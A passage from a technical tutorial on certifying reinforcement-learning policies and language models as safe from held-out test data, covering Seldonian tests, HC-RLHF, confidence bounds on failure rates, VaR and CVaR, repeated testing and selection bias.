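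A sweep is more useful when the limit is undecided or likely to change. The same 250 policies can be used for limits of 10, 25 and 100, whereas constrained training has to be repeated for each limit. The runs can also proceed in parallel, while in bisection each run must finish before the next weight can be chosen.

Testing in a simulator takes few steps compared with training. With episodes of 1,000 steps, 500 test episodes take half a million steps, or 1.4% of a 35-million-step training run. Testing all 250 policies would take as many steps as three or four training runs. On a physical robot, 125,000 test episodes would be infeasible, so the developer would have to choose a shortlist in simulation first.

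## Testing one trained policy on held-out data

The simplest filter tests a single candidate policy. The developer sets part of the data aside before training and uses it afterwards to decide whether to deploy the new policy or keep the old one. A bad policy can look good on the test data by chance, so the procedure has to limit how often that happens.

### The Seldonian procedure

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed a general framework for such tests and named it Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user chooses a failure probability δ and a function g that is positive for any policy that behaves unacceptably. For a limit d on mean cost, g is the policy's mean cost minus d. The algorithm must satisfy

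P(g(returned policy) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The usual design has four steps:

1. Split the data into a training part and a test part.
2. Use the training part to produce one candidate policy.
3. Use the test part to compute an upper confidence bound U on the candidate's g. U may fall below the true value with probability at most δ.
4. Return the candidate if U ≤ 0. Otherwise return "no solution found".

The algorithm makes an error only if it returns a candidate whose true g is positive. It returns a candidate only if U ≤ 0, so an error requires U to be below the true g, which happens with probability at most δ. This bound holds for any candidate, however bad, because training finishes before anyone uses the test data. "No solution found" counts as safe, which is reasonable if the old policy is acceptable or the system can stay switched off.

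*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) treats safety as a property of the algorithm rather than the trained policy, so this guarantee does not limit the probability that a policy is unsafe once it has passed the test. Suppose δ is 5% and training only ever produces policies slightly over the limit. In 1,000 runs, the test might pass 50 policies, all of them unsafe. The guarantee would still hold, because the algorithm returned an unsafe policy in only 5% of runs.

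The idea grew out of work on recorded data. In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) computed a lower confidence bound on a policy's expected return from episodes that other policies had generated. They then built the data split and the held-out test around that bound, requiring that the new policy's return not fall below a chosen level. The later framework lets users define the harm.

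The 2017 paper also explains that a penalty in the objective is not enough, because with finite data most reinforcement-learning algorithms may return a suboptimal policy, which can be harmful even if the objective penalizes harm. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in 2019 by Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, illustrated this with a simulated patient who has type 1 diabetes. The policy calculates how much insulin to inject before a meal, and too much causes dangerously low blood sugar. The constraint was that a new policy must not make low blood sugar more common than under the current one.

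Over 200 trials, an algorithm whose reward penalised low blood sugar often returned policies that made the problem worse. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. The penalised algorithm was essentially the same method without the constraint, so the experiment shows the value of testing but not how a well-tuned multiplier would have performed.

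### Training a candidate that can pass

A candidate with a high return is useless if it fails the test, so the algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) predicts test results during training. For each policy it considers, it uses the training data and the number of test episodes to predict the bound the test will give. It picks the policy with the highest predicted return among those predicted to pass. If none is predicted to pass, it picks the one with the best predicted bound.

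A fifth of the episodes go into training and the rest into the test. A larger test set tightens the bound but leaves less training data, which produces a worse candidate. With a small training set, the search is also more likely to overfit, finding a policy that looks excellent on those few episodes but fails the test. The paper's remedy is to search only among mixtures of a new policy and the initial one, choosing the mixing weight by cross-validation. On Mountain Car, a benchmark in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the most rigorous version of the algorithm found improvements with 900 episodes without the mixtures, but needed only 400 with them.

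### Which confidence bound to use

The proof needs a bound that really does fail with probability at most δ. For a mean cost, two common choices given n test episodes are

Hoeffding: U = sample mean + (b − a) √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) − d

Student's t: U = sample mean + t × s/√n − d

where all costs lie between a and b, s is the sample standard deviation, and t is the 1 − δ quantile of the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Hoeffding's bound holds for any distribution within the range. The t-test assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is approximately true for large samples. The 2019 paper calls algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian.

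Suppose the delivery robot from earlier (8% of episodes have a cost of 50, 2% have a cost of 200, and the mean is 8) has a limit of 7.5 on its mean cost, and δ is 5%. The policy exceeds the limit, but with 50 test episodes the t-test still passes it 22% of the time, which happens when the sample contains no cost of 200 and at most four costs of 50. With Hoeffding's bound, the margin at 50 episodes is 35, so no policy could pass. Even a policy with an observed mean cost of 5 would need about 9,600 episodes to pass.

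Thomas and colleagues found the t-test conservative when they used it to estimate a lower bound on the mean of a simulated distribution with a long upper tail. The error rate started below the permitted 5% and approached it as the sample grew. This result does not apply to limits on cost, which need an upper bound, because a long upper tail makes a lower bound too cautious but an upper bound too optimistic.

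If the limit applies to the probability that an episode fails, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact upper bound. After k failures in n independent episodes, the bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ. With no failures, it equals 1 − δ^(1/n). GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use it for acceptance tests in *CORE-RL* because normal approximations behave erratically when the failure rate is near 0, which is where a safe policy should be. They count an episode as a failure if the policy exceeds its cost budget or does not achieve the goal, because otherwise a policy could avoid violations by ending every episode early.

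Their tests are for policies from outside vendors, which the buyer can query but not inspect. *Conformal Policy Control* lists a Seldonian algorithm's inability to regulate a policy trained by someone else as a limitation. This limitation applies to the whole algorithm, which has to train its own candidate. The test alone works on any policy the developer can run, but it can only accept or reject that policy.

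### HC-RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applied the Seldonian procedure to language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is then trained to score highly on the reward model. An episode is a single response to a prompt.

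Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, separates helpfulness from harm. It trains a reward model on judgments of helpfulness and a cost model on judgments of harm, then uses a multiplier to maximise the mean reward while keeping the mean cost at or below 0. HC-RLHF makes the constraint pessimistic and adds a test. During training it requires

mean cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ d

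K = 4 t_B/√B + 2 t_n/√n

where B is the batch size, n is the number of test prompts, and t_B and t_n are quantiles of the t distribution, both about 1.3 at the chosen δ of 10%. The second term is twice the margin that the final test will apply. The first allows for noise in each batch and for the many policies that training passes through. If B is the 128 responses generated at each step in the main experiments, K is about 0.5 with 4,000 test prompts. The test's own margin is only 0.02 standard deviations, so a model that meets the training constraint should pass easily.

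After training, the model answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives the upper bound on the mean cost. The algorithm as printed compares this bound with 0 regardless of the limit, so with a limit of −12 it would accept a model with a mean cost of −5. An implementation has to subtract the limit before making this comparison.

The experiments used three small models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. HC-RLHF produced fewer harmful responses than Safe RLHF, as measured by the cost model. Its responses were also more helpful. When both methods gave safe responses, HC-RLHF's received the higher reward in 70% of cases with Llama and 92% with Qwen2.5-3B. A stricter constraint cannot raise the best achievable reward, so the gain in helpfulness must come from some other difference in training or from luck.

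A separate comparison used GPT-4o mini to judge responses to 100 new prompts. With Llama, HC-RLHF beat Safe RLHF on helpfulness by 55 to 30 and on harmlessness by 46 to 29, and the rest were ties. The difference in harmlessness is borderline statistically significant with so few prompts.

The researchers then varied the limit on mean cost for Llama. They trained on 72,000 prompts and used 4,000 held-out prompts to check whether each model met the limit.

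| Limit on mean cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | met | met | met | exceeded | exceeded |
| HC-RLHF | met | met | met | met | met |

Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this was a single trial. One model with a mean cost between −9 and −7 would produce every result in the Safe RLHF row. The table is consistent with HC-RLHF's more cautious training, but one trial is not enough to estimate how often either method fails.

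The failure-rate experiment ran HC-RLHF 30 times with Qwen2-1.5B, a limit of 0 and 1,000 resampled prompts per run. All 30 models met the limit, which gives a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, just below the permitted 10%. More importantly, all 30 candidates passed the test, so the experiment is evidence that the pessimistic constraint reliably produces acceptable candidates. Evaluating the test itself would require running it on candidates slightly over the limit and counting how many passed.

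It is also unclear what the limit means. The cost model learns only from comparisons, through a loss that depends only on the difference between two costs. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the loss unchanged, so a cost of 0 does not mark a boundary between harmless and harmful responses. Safe RLHF includes extra terms that push the costs of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down, but HC-RLHF omits them. A developer would have to calibrate the limit against human judgments of individual responses.

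The limit also applies only to the mean cost, so a model can meet it even if a small share of its responses have costs far above it. The t-test's assumption seems a smaller problem with 4,000 test prompts, unless very high costs are so rare that the sample may miss them.

### Training to a stricter limit

HC-RLHF leaves a margin by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the cost. A simpler way to leave one is to train to a stricter limit than the test uses. The closer a policy is to the test's limit, the more episodes it takes to show that it complies. Suppose at most 10% of episodes may fail and δ is 5%. A policy with a true failure rate of 8% needs roughly 1,800 test episodes to have a 90% chance of passing, while one with a true rate of 5% needs roughly 250.

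Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, use this approach for chance constraints on an episode's total cost. Their method trains the policy to meet the allowed violation rate minus 2ρ, where ρ is a margin. It then estimates the violation rate on fresh episodes and accepts the policy if the estimate plus ρ/2 is within the allowed rate. Otherwise, it returns "unresolved". The method also rounds costs up and the budget down, so a policy that satisfies the rounded constraint also satisfies the original.

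The test problem was small and artificial, with eight decision points that each offered a safe action and a risky one with a higher reward. The limit on the violation rate was 13% and ρ was 0.35 percentage points, so the training target was 12.3%, which is 2ρ below the limit. Training used 168 million simulated episodes and produced 250,000 successive policies. The method drew one of these policies at random, as its convergence theorem requires.

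The chosen policy had a true violation rate of 12.601%, which missed the training target but stayed within the limit because the margin allows for such misses. The validation run used 602,267 new episodes and estimated the rate at 12.617%. Adding ρ/2 gave 12.792%, so the policy passed. The theory also limits the risk of wrongly rejecting a policy. With these settings, any candidate with a true rate of 12.65% or less has at least a 95% chance of being accepted.

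The validation run was so long because its margin comes from an inequality that holds for any violation rate. An exact binomial test would have needed about 76,000 episodes to give this policy a 95% chance of passing. Choosing the policy at random also gave up some return. The chosen policy had a return of 4.30, while the last policy in the run had a return of 4.36 and a true violation rate of 12.77%.

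In this simulator, validation required less than 0.4% as many episodes as training. The training theorem shows only that the candidate is approximately stationary on average, meaning that small changes to it would bring little improvement. It does not guarantee that the candidate will pass validation. The safety guarantee comes entirely from the validation episodes, so it would hold even if the training theorem's assumptions were false.

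### Testing again after a failure

When a candidate fails, the natural reaction is to retrain and try again. This creates two problems with different remedies.

Errors accumulate over repeated tests. Suppose every candidate is slightly over the limit and each test has a 5% chance of passing it. After ten tests, each on fresh, independent data, the chance that at least one candidate has passed is still 40%. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper's upper bound on the chance of accepting at least one unsafe policy over k rounds from 2δ to kδ.

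The remedy is to divide δ among the tests. A developer who plans at most ten attempts and wants an overall failure probability of 5% can run each test at 0.5%. If there is no limit on attempts, they can assign δ/2 to the first, δ/4 to the second, and so on. Dividing δ adds fairly few episodes. Certifying a failure rate of at most 5% takes 59 episodes without a failure at δ = 5%, and 104 at δ = 0.5%. The same division works for several candidates tested side by side, although better corrections exist for that case.

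The other problem is leakage, where information from the test data gets into training. Suppose the robot collides in 15 of 200 held-out building layouts. If the developer trains on those 15 layouts and tests on the same 200, the new policy may pass because it has learned those 15. Dividing δ does not help, because the test data have become training data, so the developer needs new layouts for the test.

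Reusing the test data is legitimate if the developer learns only that the candidate failed and responds with the next training run on a list drawn up beforehand. The test data then affect only where the sequence of candidates stops. The overall error probability is at most the sum of the error probabilities of the individual tests, so dividing δ among the tests is enough to keep it at or below δ. This no longer holds if the developer adjusts the next run after looking at the size of the violation or at individual test episodes.

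The 2015 paper by Thomas and colleagues includes Daedalus, an algorithm for repeated policy improvement that follows similar rules. In each round, Daedalus collects new episodes with the best policy accepted so far, adds a fifth of them to the training data and the rest to the test data, and tests a new candidate. If the candidate fails, Daedalus keeps the test episodes and adds more. After accepting a policy, it discards all the test episodes, because the accepted policy will generate the next training data, which will therefore depend on the old test results.

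A variant called Daedalus2 keeps the old test episodes. The paper recommends it even though the proof does not cover it, arguing that the bias is small and that a growing test set is a large advantage. In the paper's experiments, the rate of wrongly accepted policies was below 0.6% on Mountain Car and zero on the other two tasks, against a permitted 5%. This is reassuring for those tasks, but a developer who needs the guarantee should use fresh data.

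### When conditions change after deployment

A passing result also holds only if deployment resembles the test. Suppose the robot fails in 2% of episodes on dry floors and 20% on wet ones, and at most 5% of all episodes may fail. If a tenth of the test episodes have wet floors, the overall failure rate is 3.8%, and the policy can pass. If floors are wet in half the episodes during a rainy season, the same policy fails in 11% of them overall.

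Chittepu and colleagues assume that a language model receives the same distribution of prompts in training and deployment, but they warn that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection. A test on ordinary prompts would then underestimate the risk. A passing result also applies only to the system as tested, so a model that is fine-tuned further must be tested again.

One precaution is to test each condition separately. If the robot's failure rate is within the limit on both dry and wet floors, it is within the limit for any mixture of the two. Here the wet-floor test would fail, and the developer could restrict the robot to dry floors. GS and colleagues similarly test a policy over a grid of noise levels, adding noise to its observations and actions. They compute a bound at each grid point and allow the policy to operate only in the settings that pass. Each setting needs its own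 test episodes, and certifying them all together requires dividing δ among them. The result covers only the kinds of disturbance in the grid.

Developers can also monitor the policy after deployment. If the robot's failure rate is 3.8%, an alarm that goes off at nine or more failures in 100 episodes has a 1.4% chance of going off falsely. If the rate has risen to 11%, it has a 78% chance of going off within the first 100 episodes. A more sensitive alarm would catch the change sooner but interrupt normal operation more often. Monitoring also requires someone to observe the failures, which is easy for collisions but harder for bad advice from a language model.

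When the alarm goes off, the developer can return to the old policy if it is acceptable under the new conditions. They can then recalibrate by collecting test episodes from those conditions and repeating the test. If the current policy fails, they need a new candidate and fresh test data. To get a guarantee that covers all the repeated tests, they again need to divide δ among them.

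## Bounding tail risk from a limited number of episodes

The tests so far bounded a mean cost or a failure rate. Limits on VaR and CVaR depend on the worst episodes, and a test sample contains few of them. A sample of 500 episodes includes about 50 from the worst 10% and five from the worst 1%. Several bounds give a certificate for these measures from n independent episodes of one fixed policy. They differ in how many episodes they need and what they assume about the costs.

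### Bounding a quantile by counting

One of the observed costs can serve as an upper bound on VaR. Each episode has a probability of at least α of costing VaR_α or more. The r-th largest cost is below VaR_α only if fewer than r episodes cost that much, so

P(r-th largest cost < VaR_α) ≤ P(Binomial(n, α) < r).

The developer uses the largest r for which the right-hand side is at most δ. This rule works for any cost distribution, including one with ties. For scores where low values are bad, *StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) uses the r-th smallest score as a lower bound on the α-quantile.

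With r = 1, the bound is the lowest of n returns, and it fails with probability (1 − α)^n. For α = 10% and δ = 5%, it is valid only from n = 29, because 0.9^28 is 5.2% and 0.9^29 is 4.7%. At the same δ, a bound on the 5% quantile needs 59 episodes and one on the 1% quantile needs 299. With fewer episodes, the lowest return would fail as a bound too often, so Shihab and colleagues use the lowest possible score if they know it and minus infinity otherwise.

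If the developer has already set a limit d, checking that the r-th largest cost is at most d is equivalent to using a Clopper–Pearson bound to test the share of episodes whose cost exceeds d. The order-statistic check also shows which other limits the policy would have met.

Quantile bounds can be loose when costs take only a few values. The delivery robot's cost is 50 in 8% of episodes, 200 in 2% and 0 otherwise, so its VaR for the worst 10% is 0. With 500 test episodes, the bound is the 39th largest cost, which is almost always 50 because about 50 episodes have a positive cost. More data will not fix this, because no test can distinguish a policy with positive costs in exactly 10% of episodes from one with positive costs in slightly more. For the worst 5%, the VaR is 50 and the bound from 500 episodes is the 17th largest cost, which equals 50 in about 97% of tests.

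### Bounding the whole distribution

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality bounds every quantile at once. Let F(x) be the probability that an episode costs at most x, and F̂(x) the share of test episodes that do. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|F̂(x) − F(x)| ≤ √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) for every x.

The inequality holds for any cost distribution F, provided the episodes are independent. With n = 500 episodes and δ = 5%, the half-width of the band is 0.061, which is more than half of the 0.10 probability in a 10% tail. The resulting bound on the worst-10% VaR is the 20th largest cost, compared with the 39th largest under the exact binomial rule.

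| Test episodes | Rank from the top, exact binomial | Rank from the top, DKW |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1 | none |
| 100 | 5 | none |
| 200 | 13 | 1 |
| 500 | 39 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 85 | 58 |
| 10,000 | 951 | 865 |

A safety certificate only has to bound how much worse the true tail could be than the estimate, so the one-sided version of the band is enough. This version replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ), which lowers the margin at n = 500 to 0.055.

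DKW is loose in the tail because its margin is the same everywhere, although F̂ varies much less near 0 and 1 than in the middle. With 1,000 episodes, the one-sided margin is 0.039, which is about 2.4 standard deviations of F̂ at the median but almost nine at the 98% quantile.

The Berk–Jones band adapts its width. If costs are continuous, the value of F at the i-th smallest cost follows a Beta(i, n − i + 1) distribution, whatever the policy. The band therefore sets

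F(i-th smallest cost) ≥ the s-quantile of Beta(i, n − i + 1), for all i,

where software chooses s so that all n statements hold together with probability 1 − δ. Setting s = δ/n is always sufficient, and the exact value is larger, which makes the band tighter. Even with s = δ/n, the band for 1,000 episodes leaves at most 1% of the probability above the largest observed cost, while one-sided DKW leaves 3.9%. Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, tighten the band further for tail measures by dropping the low ranks, which have no effect on the tail.

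A band is useful when the developer has not yet chosen a risk measure. The developer can use one band to bound the mean, VaR and CVaR for any α, even after looking at the data, and all the bounds hold together with probability 1 − δ. However, each bound is wider than one designed for a single measure. On an image-labelling task with losses between 0 and 1, Snell and colleagues obtained a VaR bound of 0.166 from a single order statistic, 0.179 from Berk–Jones and 0.287 from DKW. For CVaR, the truncated Berk–Jones band gave 0.419 and the ordinary one 0.453, while DKW gave 1, the largest possible loss. The actual CVaR was about 0.21, so even the tightest of these bounds was about twice the true value.

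### From a fixed threshold to CVaR

The minimum formula for CVaR gives a simple route to a certificate. Any fixed t satisfies

CVaR_α(C) ≤ t + E[(C − t)⁺]/α,

so an upper bound on this mean is also an upper bound on CVaR. If the developer fixes t before the test and no episode can cost more than b, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

CVaR_α(C) ≤ t + (average of (Cᵢ − t)⁺)/α + ((b − t)/α) √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

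Suppose the robot's test episodes match its true frequencies exactly, so the estimated CVaR of the worst 10% is 80, and the maximum cost b is 200. With t = 0, each term of the average lies between 0 and 2,000 after division by α. With 1,000 episodes, the margin is 77 and the bound is 157. With 10,000 episodes, the bound is 104. Choosing t = 50 lowers these bounds to 138 and 98, because the margin scales with the range between t and b.

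The sample value of t that minimises the estimate is not a legitimate choice in this formula, because t then depends on the test data. The one-sided DKW band removes the problem. It gives a bound that Thomas and Learned-Miller published in 2019:

CVaR_α(C) ≤ b − (1/α) Σᵢ (C₍ᵢ₊₁₎ − C₍ᵢ₎) × (i/n − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) − (1 − α))⁺

where C₍₁₎ to C₍ₙ₎ are the sorted costs, C₍ₙ₊₁₎ = b, and δ is at most 50%. The calculation moves a share of the cheapest episodes, equal to the DKW margin, to the maximum cost and recomputes CVaR. With 1,000 episodes, the robot's worst 10% then consists of 5.87% at 200 and 4.13% at 50, which gives 138 again. This is no coincidence. The one-sided DKW margin equals Hoeffding's, and it holds for all thresholds at once, so the result is the best Hoeffding bound over every t, at no extra cost.

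*Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) describes these bounds as tighter than earlier ones by Brown (2007). One of Brown's inequalities, restated in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), limits how far the estimate can exceed the true CVaR. For costs between a and b, the margin is ((b − a)/α) √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). A cost certificate has to limit instead how far the true CVaR can exceed the estimate, so a developer should check which direction a formula bounds before using it.

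An exact binomial bound can do better still. Treating every cost above t as if it were b gives

CVaR_α(C) ≤ t + (b − t) × P(C > t)/α,

and Clopper–Pearson bounds the probability. With t = 50 and 20 costs above 50 in 1,000 episodes, that probability is at most 2.9%, so the CVaR is at most 93.

| Bound on the robot's CVaR, true value 80 | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, t = 0 | 157 | 104 |
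| Hoeffding, t = 50 | 138 | 98 |
| One-sided DKW | 138 | 98 |
| Berk–Jones with s = δ/n | 115 | 90 |
| Exact binomial, t = 50 | 93 | 84 |

To certify a limit of 100 with these sample frequencies, the developer would need about 8,400 episodes with DKW but only about 550 with the exact binomial bound. The example favors the binomial bound because all the robot's costs above 50 equal the maximum. If those costs were 60 instead, the bound would still be 93, although the true CVaR would be 52. The developer can look for a suitable t in the training episodes.

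### Why CVaR needs a maximum cost

Every CVaR bound in the table uses the maximum cost b. Without it, no finite bound can be valid for all cost distributions. Suppose a catastrophe with a cost of one million occurs in 0.2% of episodes. The catastrophe adds 0.002 × 1,000,000/0.10 = 20,000 to the CVaR of the worst 10%, but there is a 13.5% chance that 1,000 test episodes contain no catastrophe. If the catastrophe's cost were high enough, the true CVaR would exceed any bound calculated from such a sample. VaR does not have this problem, because it does not depend on how large the costs beyond it are.

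The maximum has to come from knowledge of the task, not from the largest observed cost. For example, it could be a cap on the cost per step multiplied by the number of steps. A cautious maximum can make the bound much looser. If the developer knew only that the robot's cost never exceeds 1,000, the DKW bound from 1,000 episodes would rise from 138 to 448. Capping the recorded costs at 200 would lower the bound again, but the certificate would then cover only the CVaR of the capped cost, not damage beyond the cap.

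For returns, the relevant limit is the lowest possible return. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) applied the DKW band to simulated models whose total reward is never negative. In one model, the reward was the number of draws a collector needs to complete a set of coupons. With 100 runs, the estimated average of the lowest 30% of outcomes was 8.90, with an interval from 4.56 to 10.14. With 1,000 runs, the interval narrowed to between 7.28 and 9.21. These upper bounds were finite because, once the band is narrow enough, the unseen extremes lie outside the lower tail. The mean had no finite upper bound in either case, because the number of draws has no maximum.

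The alternative is to assume something about the tail. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) derives bounds for unbounded costs that are sub-Gaussian or sub-exponential. Roughly, the probability of a very high cost must fall at least as fast as it does under a normal or an exponential distribution. A physical argument might justify such an assumption, but test data cannot confirm it because the assumption concerns costs too rare to appear in the sample.

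### The large-sample approximation

Chen and colleagues avoid most of this conservatism by treating the CVaR estimate as approximately normal. The estimate is an L-statistic, meaning a weighted sum of sorted observations, and their bound is

estimated CVaR + z × σ̂/√n, with σ̂² = (1/α²) × sample variance of max(Cᵢ, estimated VaR),

where z is the 1 − δ quantile of the standard normal distribution, 1.645 for δ = 5%. Here the robot's bound would be 96 with 1,000 episodes and 85 with 10,000. The proof assumes bounded costs with a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function, and its guarantee holds only in the limit of large n. The maximum cost does not appear in the formula, but a very large maximum means that the approximation may need a very large sample.

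The theorem does not cover the robot's costs because they are discrete. With 50 test episodes, there is a 36% chance that none costs 200. If six or more cost 50 and the rest nothing, the estimated CVaR is 50 and the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the bound is also 50, below the true value of 80. Most other samples without a cost of 200 also produce a bound below 80. Such samples alone make the bound wrong in about 30% of tests, instead of the intended 5%.

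The approximation can also fail with more data. In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) used it to limit the CVaR of missed labels in tumour images, photographs and short texts. With 200 calibration examples, it kept the CVaR within the limit in only about 84% of 1,000 repetitions, and they judged it invalid. Order statistics and Berk–Jones kept it within the limit in every repetition but were far more cautious than necessary.

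The paper's own method succeeded in 92.5% to 95.9% of repetitions. It sorts the n calibration losses, which divide the possible range into n + 1 bins. Each of m future losses will fall in one of these bins, and every possible set of bin counts is equally likely when averaged over random calibration samples. The method draws many sets of counts, assigns each future loss the highest value in its bin, and takes the 1 − δ quantile of the resulting risks. The top bin ends at the maximum loss, so this method needs a known maximum too. The sets of counts are not equally likely given one particular calibration sample, which makes the argument more delicate than the proof for a DKW or Berk–Jones band. A developer who wants the simplest guarantee might still prefer a band.

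Shihab and colleagues compared bounds on the lowest 10% quantile of a quality score from 0 to 100, using 2,500 prompts per trial. Each method selected one of 24 language-model configurations, with 500 trials in all. The gap is the average distance between the certified score and the selected configuration's true quantile.

| Method | Trials with a valid bound (target 95%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
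| Exact binomial | 96.0% | 2.7 |
| L-statistic | 93.6% | 2.9 |
| Bootstrap | 91.0% | 4.2 |
| Berk–Jones | 98.0% | 6.5 |
| DKW | 99.0% | 10.4 |

Sampling error could explain the L-statistic's shortfall but not the bootstrap's. The approximation seems to offer little for a quantile, because the exact rule was valid and at least as tight. It is more attractive for CVaR, where exact alternatives are often loose. Chen and colleagues calibrated on 6,000 prompts and found that the L-statistic, DKW and Berk–Jones methods all kept CVaR within the limit. The L-statistic was the least conservative, and its advantage grew as the tail share shrank.

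### Certificates for decisions and for predictions

A fixed t can also be part of the decision rule. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) certifies the CVaR of single decisions, such as a wireless base station's choice of beam direction. For each t on a grid, the station chooses the beam that minimises the predicted excess loss above t. Each t therefore defines a different policy, and the procedure has to divide δ among these policies. It applies Hoeffding's inequality to each policy and deploys the one with the lowest bound if that bound is within the limit.

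The loss was the share of capacity lost, between 0 and 1, and the limit on the CVaR of the worst 20% was 0.25. With 12,000 calibration samples and 30 values of t, the margin is about 0.08 if no t is negative, so a policy passes only if its estimated CVaR is below about 0.17. A method based on VaR exceeded the limit in 53.4% of 500 redraws of the test channels, while the CVaR method never did. These redraws do not measure how often calibration would go wrong, because that would require redrawing the calibration samples.

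In *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) trained simulated walking robots, froze the policies, and ran each for 100 validation episodes. They then trained a neural network with random weights to predict the discounted return from a given state. Their certificate, at δ = 2.5%, is an upper bound on the network's expected squared prediction error, not on the return itself, a quantile of the return or its CVaR.

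The bound uses PAC-Bayes theory, which limits the average error of a randomised predictor. In its basic form, for errors scaled to lie between 0 and 1,

kl(observed error ‖ true error) ≤ (KL(ρ ‖ ρ₀) + ln(2√N/δ))/N,

where ρ is the distribution over networks after fitting, ρ₀ is one chosen without the N data points in the bound, and KL measures how far apart they are. The left-hand side is the same kind of distance between two probabilities. Tasdighi and colleagues split the data into as many as six parts and use earlier parts to choose a better ρ₀ for later ones, which tightened the bound. For policies with more training, the bounds from this recursive method had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual test error in almost all environments.

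A small prediction error means that returns are predictable, but they could still be low. For example, a robot that always falls over at the first step could receive an excellent certificate. The certificate would be more useful alongside a separate bound on the return. The theory also assumes independent data points, but states from the same episode share much of their future reward. Tasdighi and colleagues thin the data to reduce this dependence, but the remaining states are still not independent.

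### When episodes are not independent

Dependence within an episode is harmless if the episode contributes only its total cost, but dependence between episodes leaves the sample with less information than n independent episodes would provide. Shihab and colleagues audited the exact binomial bound on simulated robot tasks, with a target of 95%.

| Unit of calibration data | Correlation between successive units | Bounds valid |
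|---|---|---|
| Independent whole trajectories | 0 | 95.7% |
| Sequential chunks | 0.3 | 91.8% |
| Sequential chunks | 0.6 | 83.9% |
| Independent blocks | 0 | 95.1% |

The correlation within units was 0.6 in all four cases, so it cannot explain the differences. Cutting one long run into chunks raised the failure rate from 4.3% to as much as 16.1%.

The bound fails more often when episodes are more strongly dependent. Suppose a developer tests the delivery robot in 100 randomly chosen buildings, with ten episodes in each. In just over 10% of all buildings, every episode ends in a collision, and in the others none does, so the true worst-10% VaR is the cost of a collision. The developer treats the 1,000 episodes as independent and uses the 85th largest cost as the bound on the worst-10% VaR. This is too low whenever the sample contains eight or fewer of the bad buildings, which happens about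 32% of the time. The sample has only 100 independent observations, one per building, so the correct bound is the fifth largest of those 100 costs.

Similar dependence arises if a worn part or half-empty battery carries over from one episode to the next, if several runs use the same random seed, or if test prompts are paraphrases of one another. Shihab and colleagues warn against estimating an "effective sample size" and inserting it into the exact formula, since the binomial proof does not cover that step. A safer remedy is to use a larger independent unit, such as a building. The developer can draw one episode at random from each building, or use each building's worst episode, which is valid but more cautious. With a fixed budget of 1,000 episodes, visiting 1,000 buildings once each would give a much tighter bound than visiting 100 buildings ten times each.

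## Choosing among many candidates

A developer with a pool of trained policies usually tests several and deploys the one that does best. Which policy does best depends partly on luck, so a bound that is valid for a policy fixed in advance may not be valid for the one selected.

### Why the best-looking candidate disappoints

Suppose at most 10% of episodes may fail, and a developer tests each of 20 policies on a separate set of 100 episodes. If every policy has a true failure rate of 12%, each has a 33% chance of failing 10 times or fewer and so looking acceptable. The chance that at least one looks acceptable is 99.97%. The policy with the fewest failures has about 6.3 on average, roughly half the 12 expected from its true failure rate.

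Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse. For normally distributed errors, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows that the best-measured of K candidates is overstated on average by

(1 − h²) × σ × κ_K

plus any error common to all candidates, which averages zero on fresh data. σ is the standard deviation of the measured results across candidates, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. In the example, the policies do not really differ, so h² is 0. With σ at 3.25 percentage points and κ at 1.87, the formula predicts an overstatement of 6.1 points. The exact figure is 5.7, since failure counts are not quite normal.

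A filter biases results even when there is only one candidate. Suppose a change makes a policy worse by an amount e, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of e. If the developer accepts the change only when it appears to help, the measured effect of an accepted change is too high by 1.53e on average. The score used to accept a policy is therefore a poor estimate of its performance, and an unbiased estimate needs new episodes.

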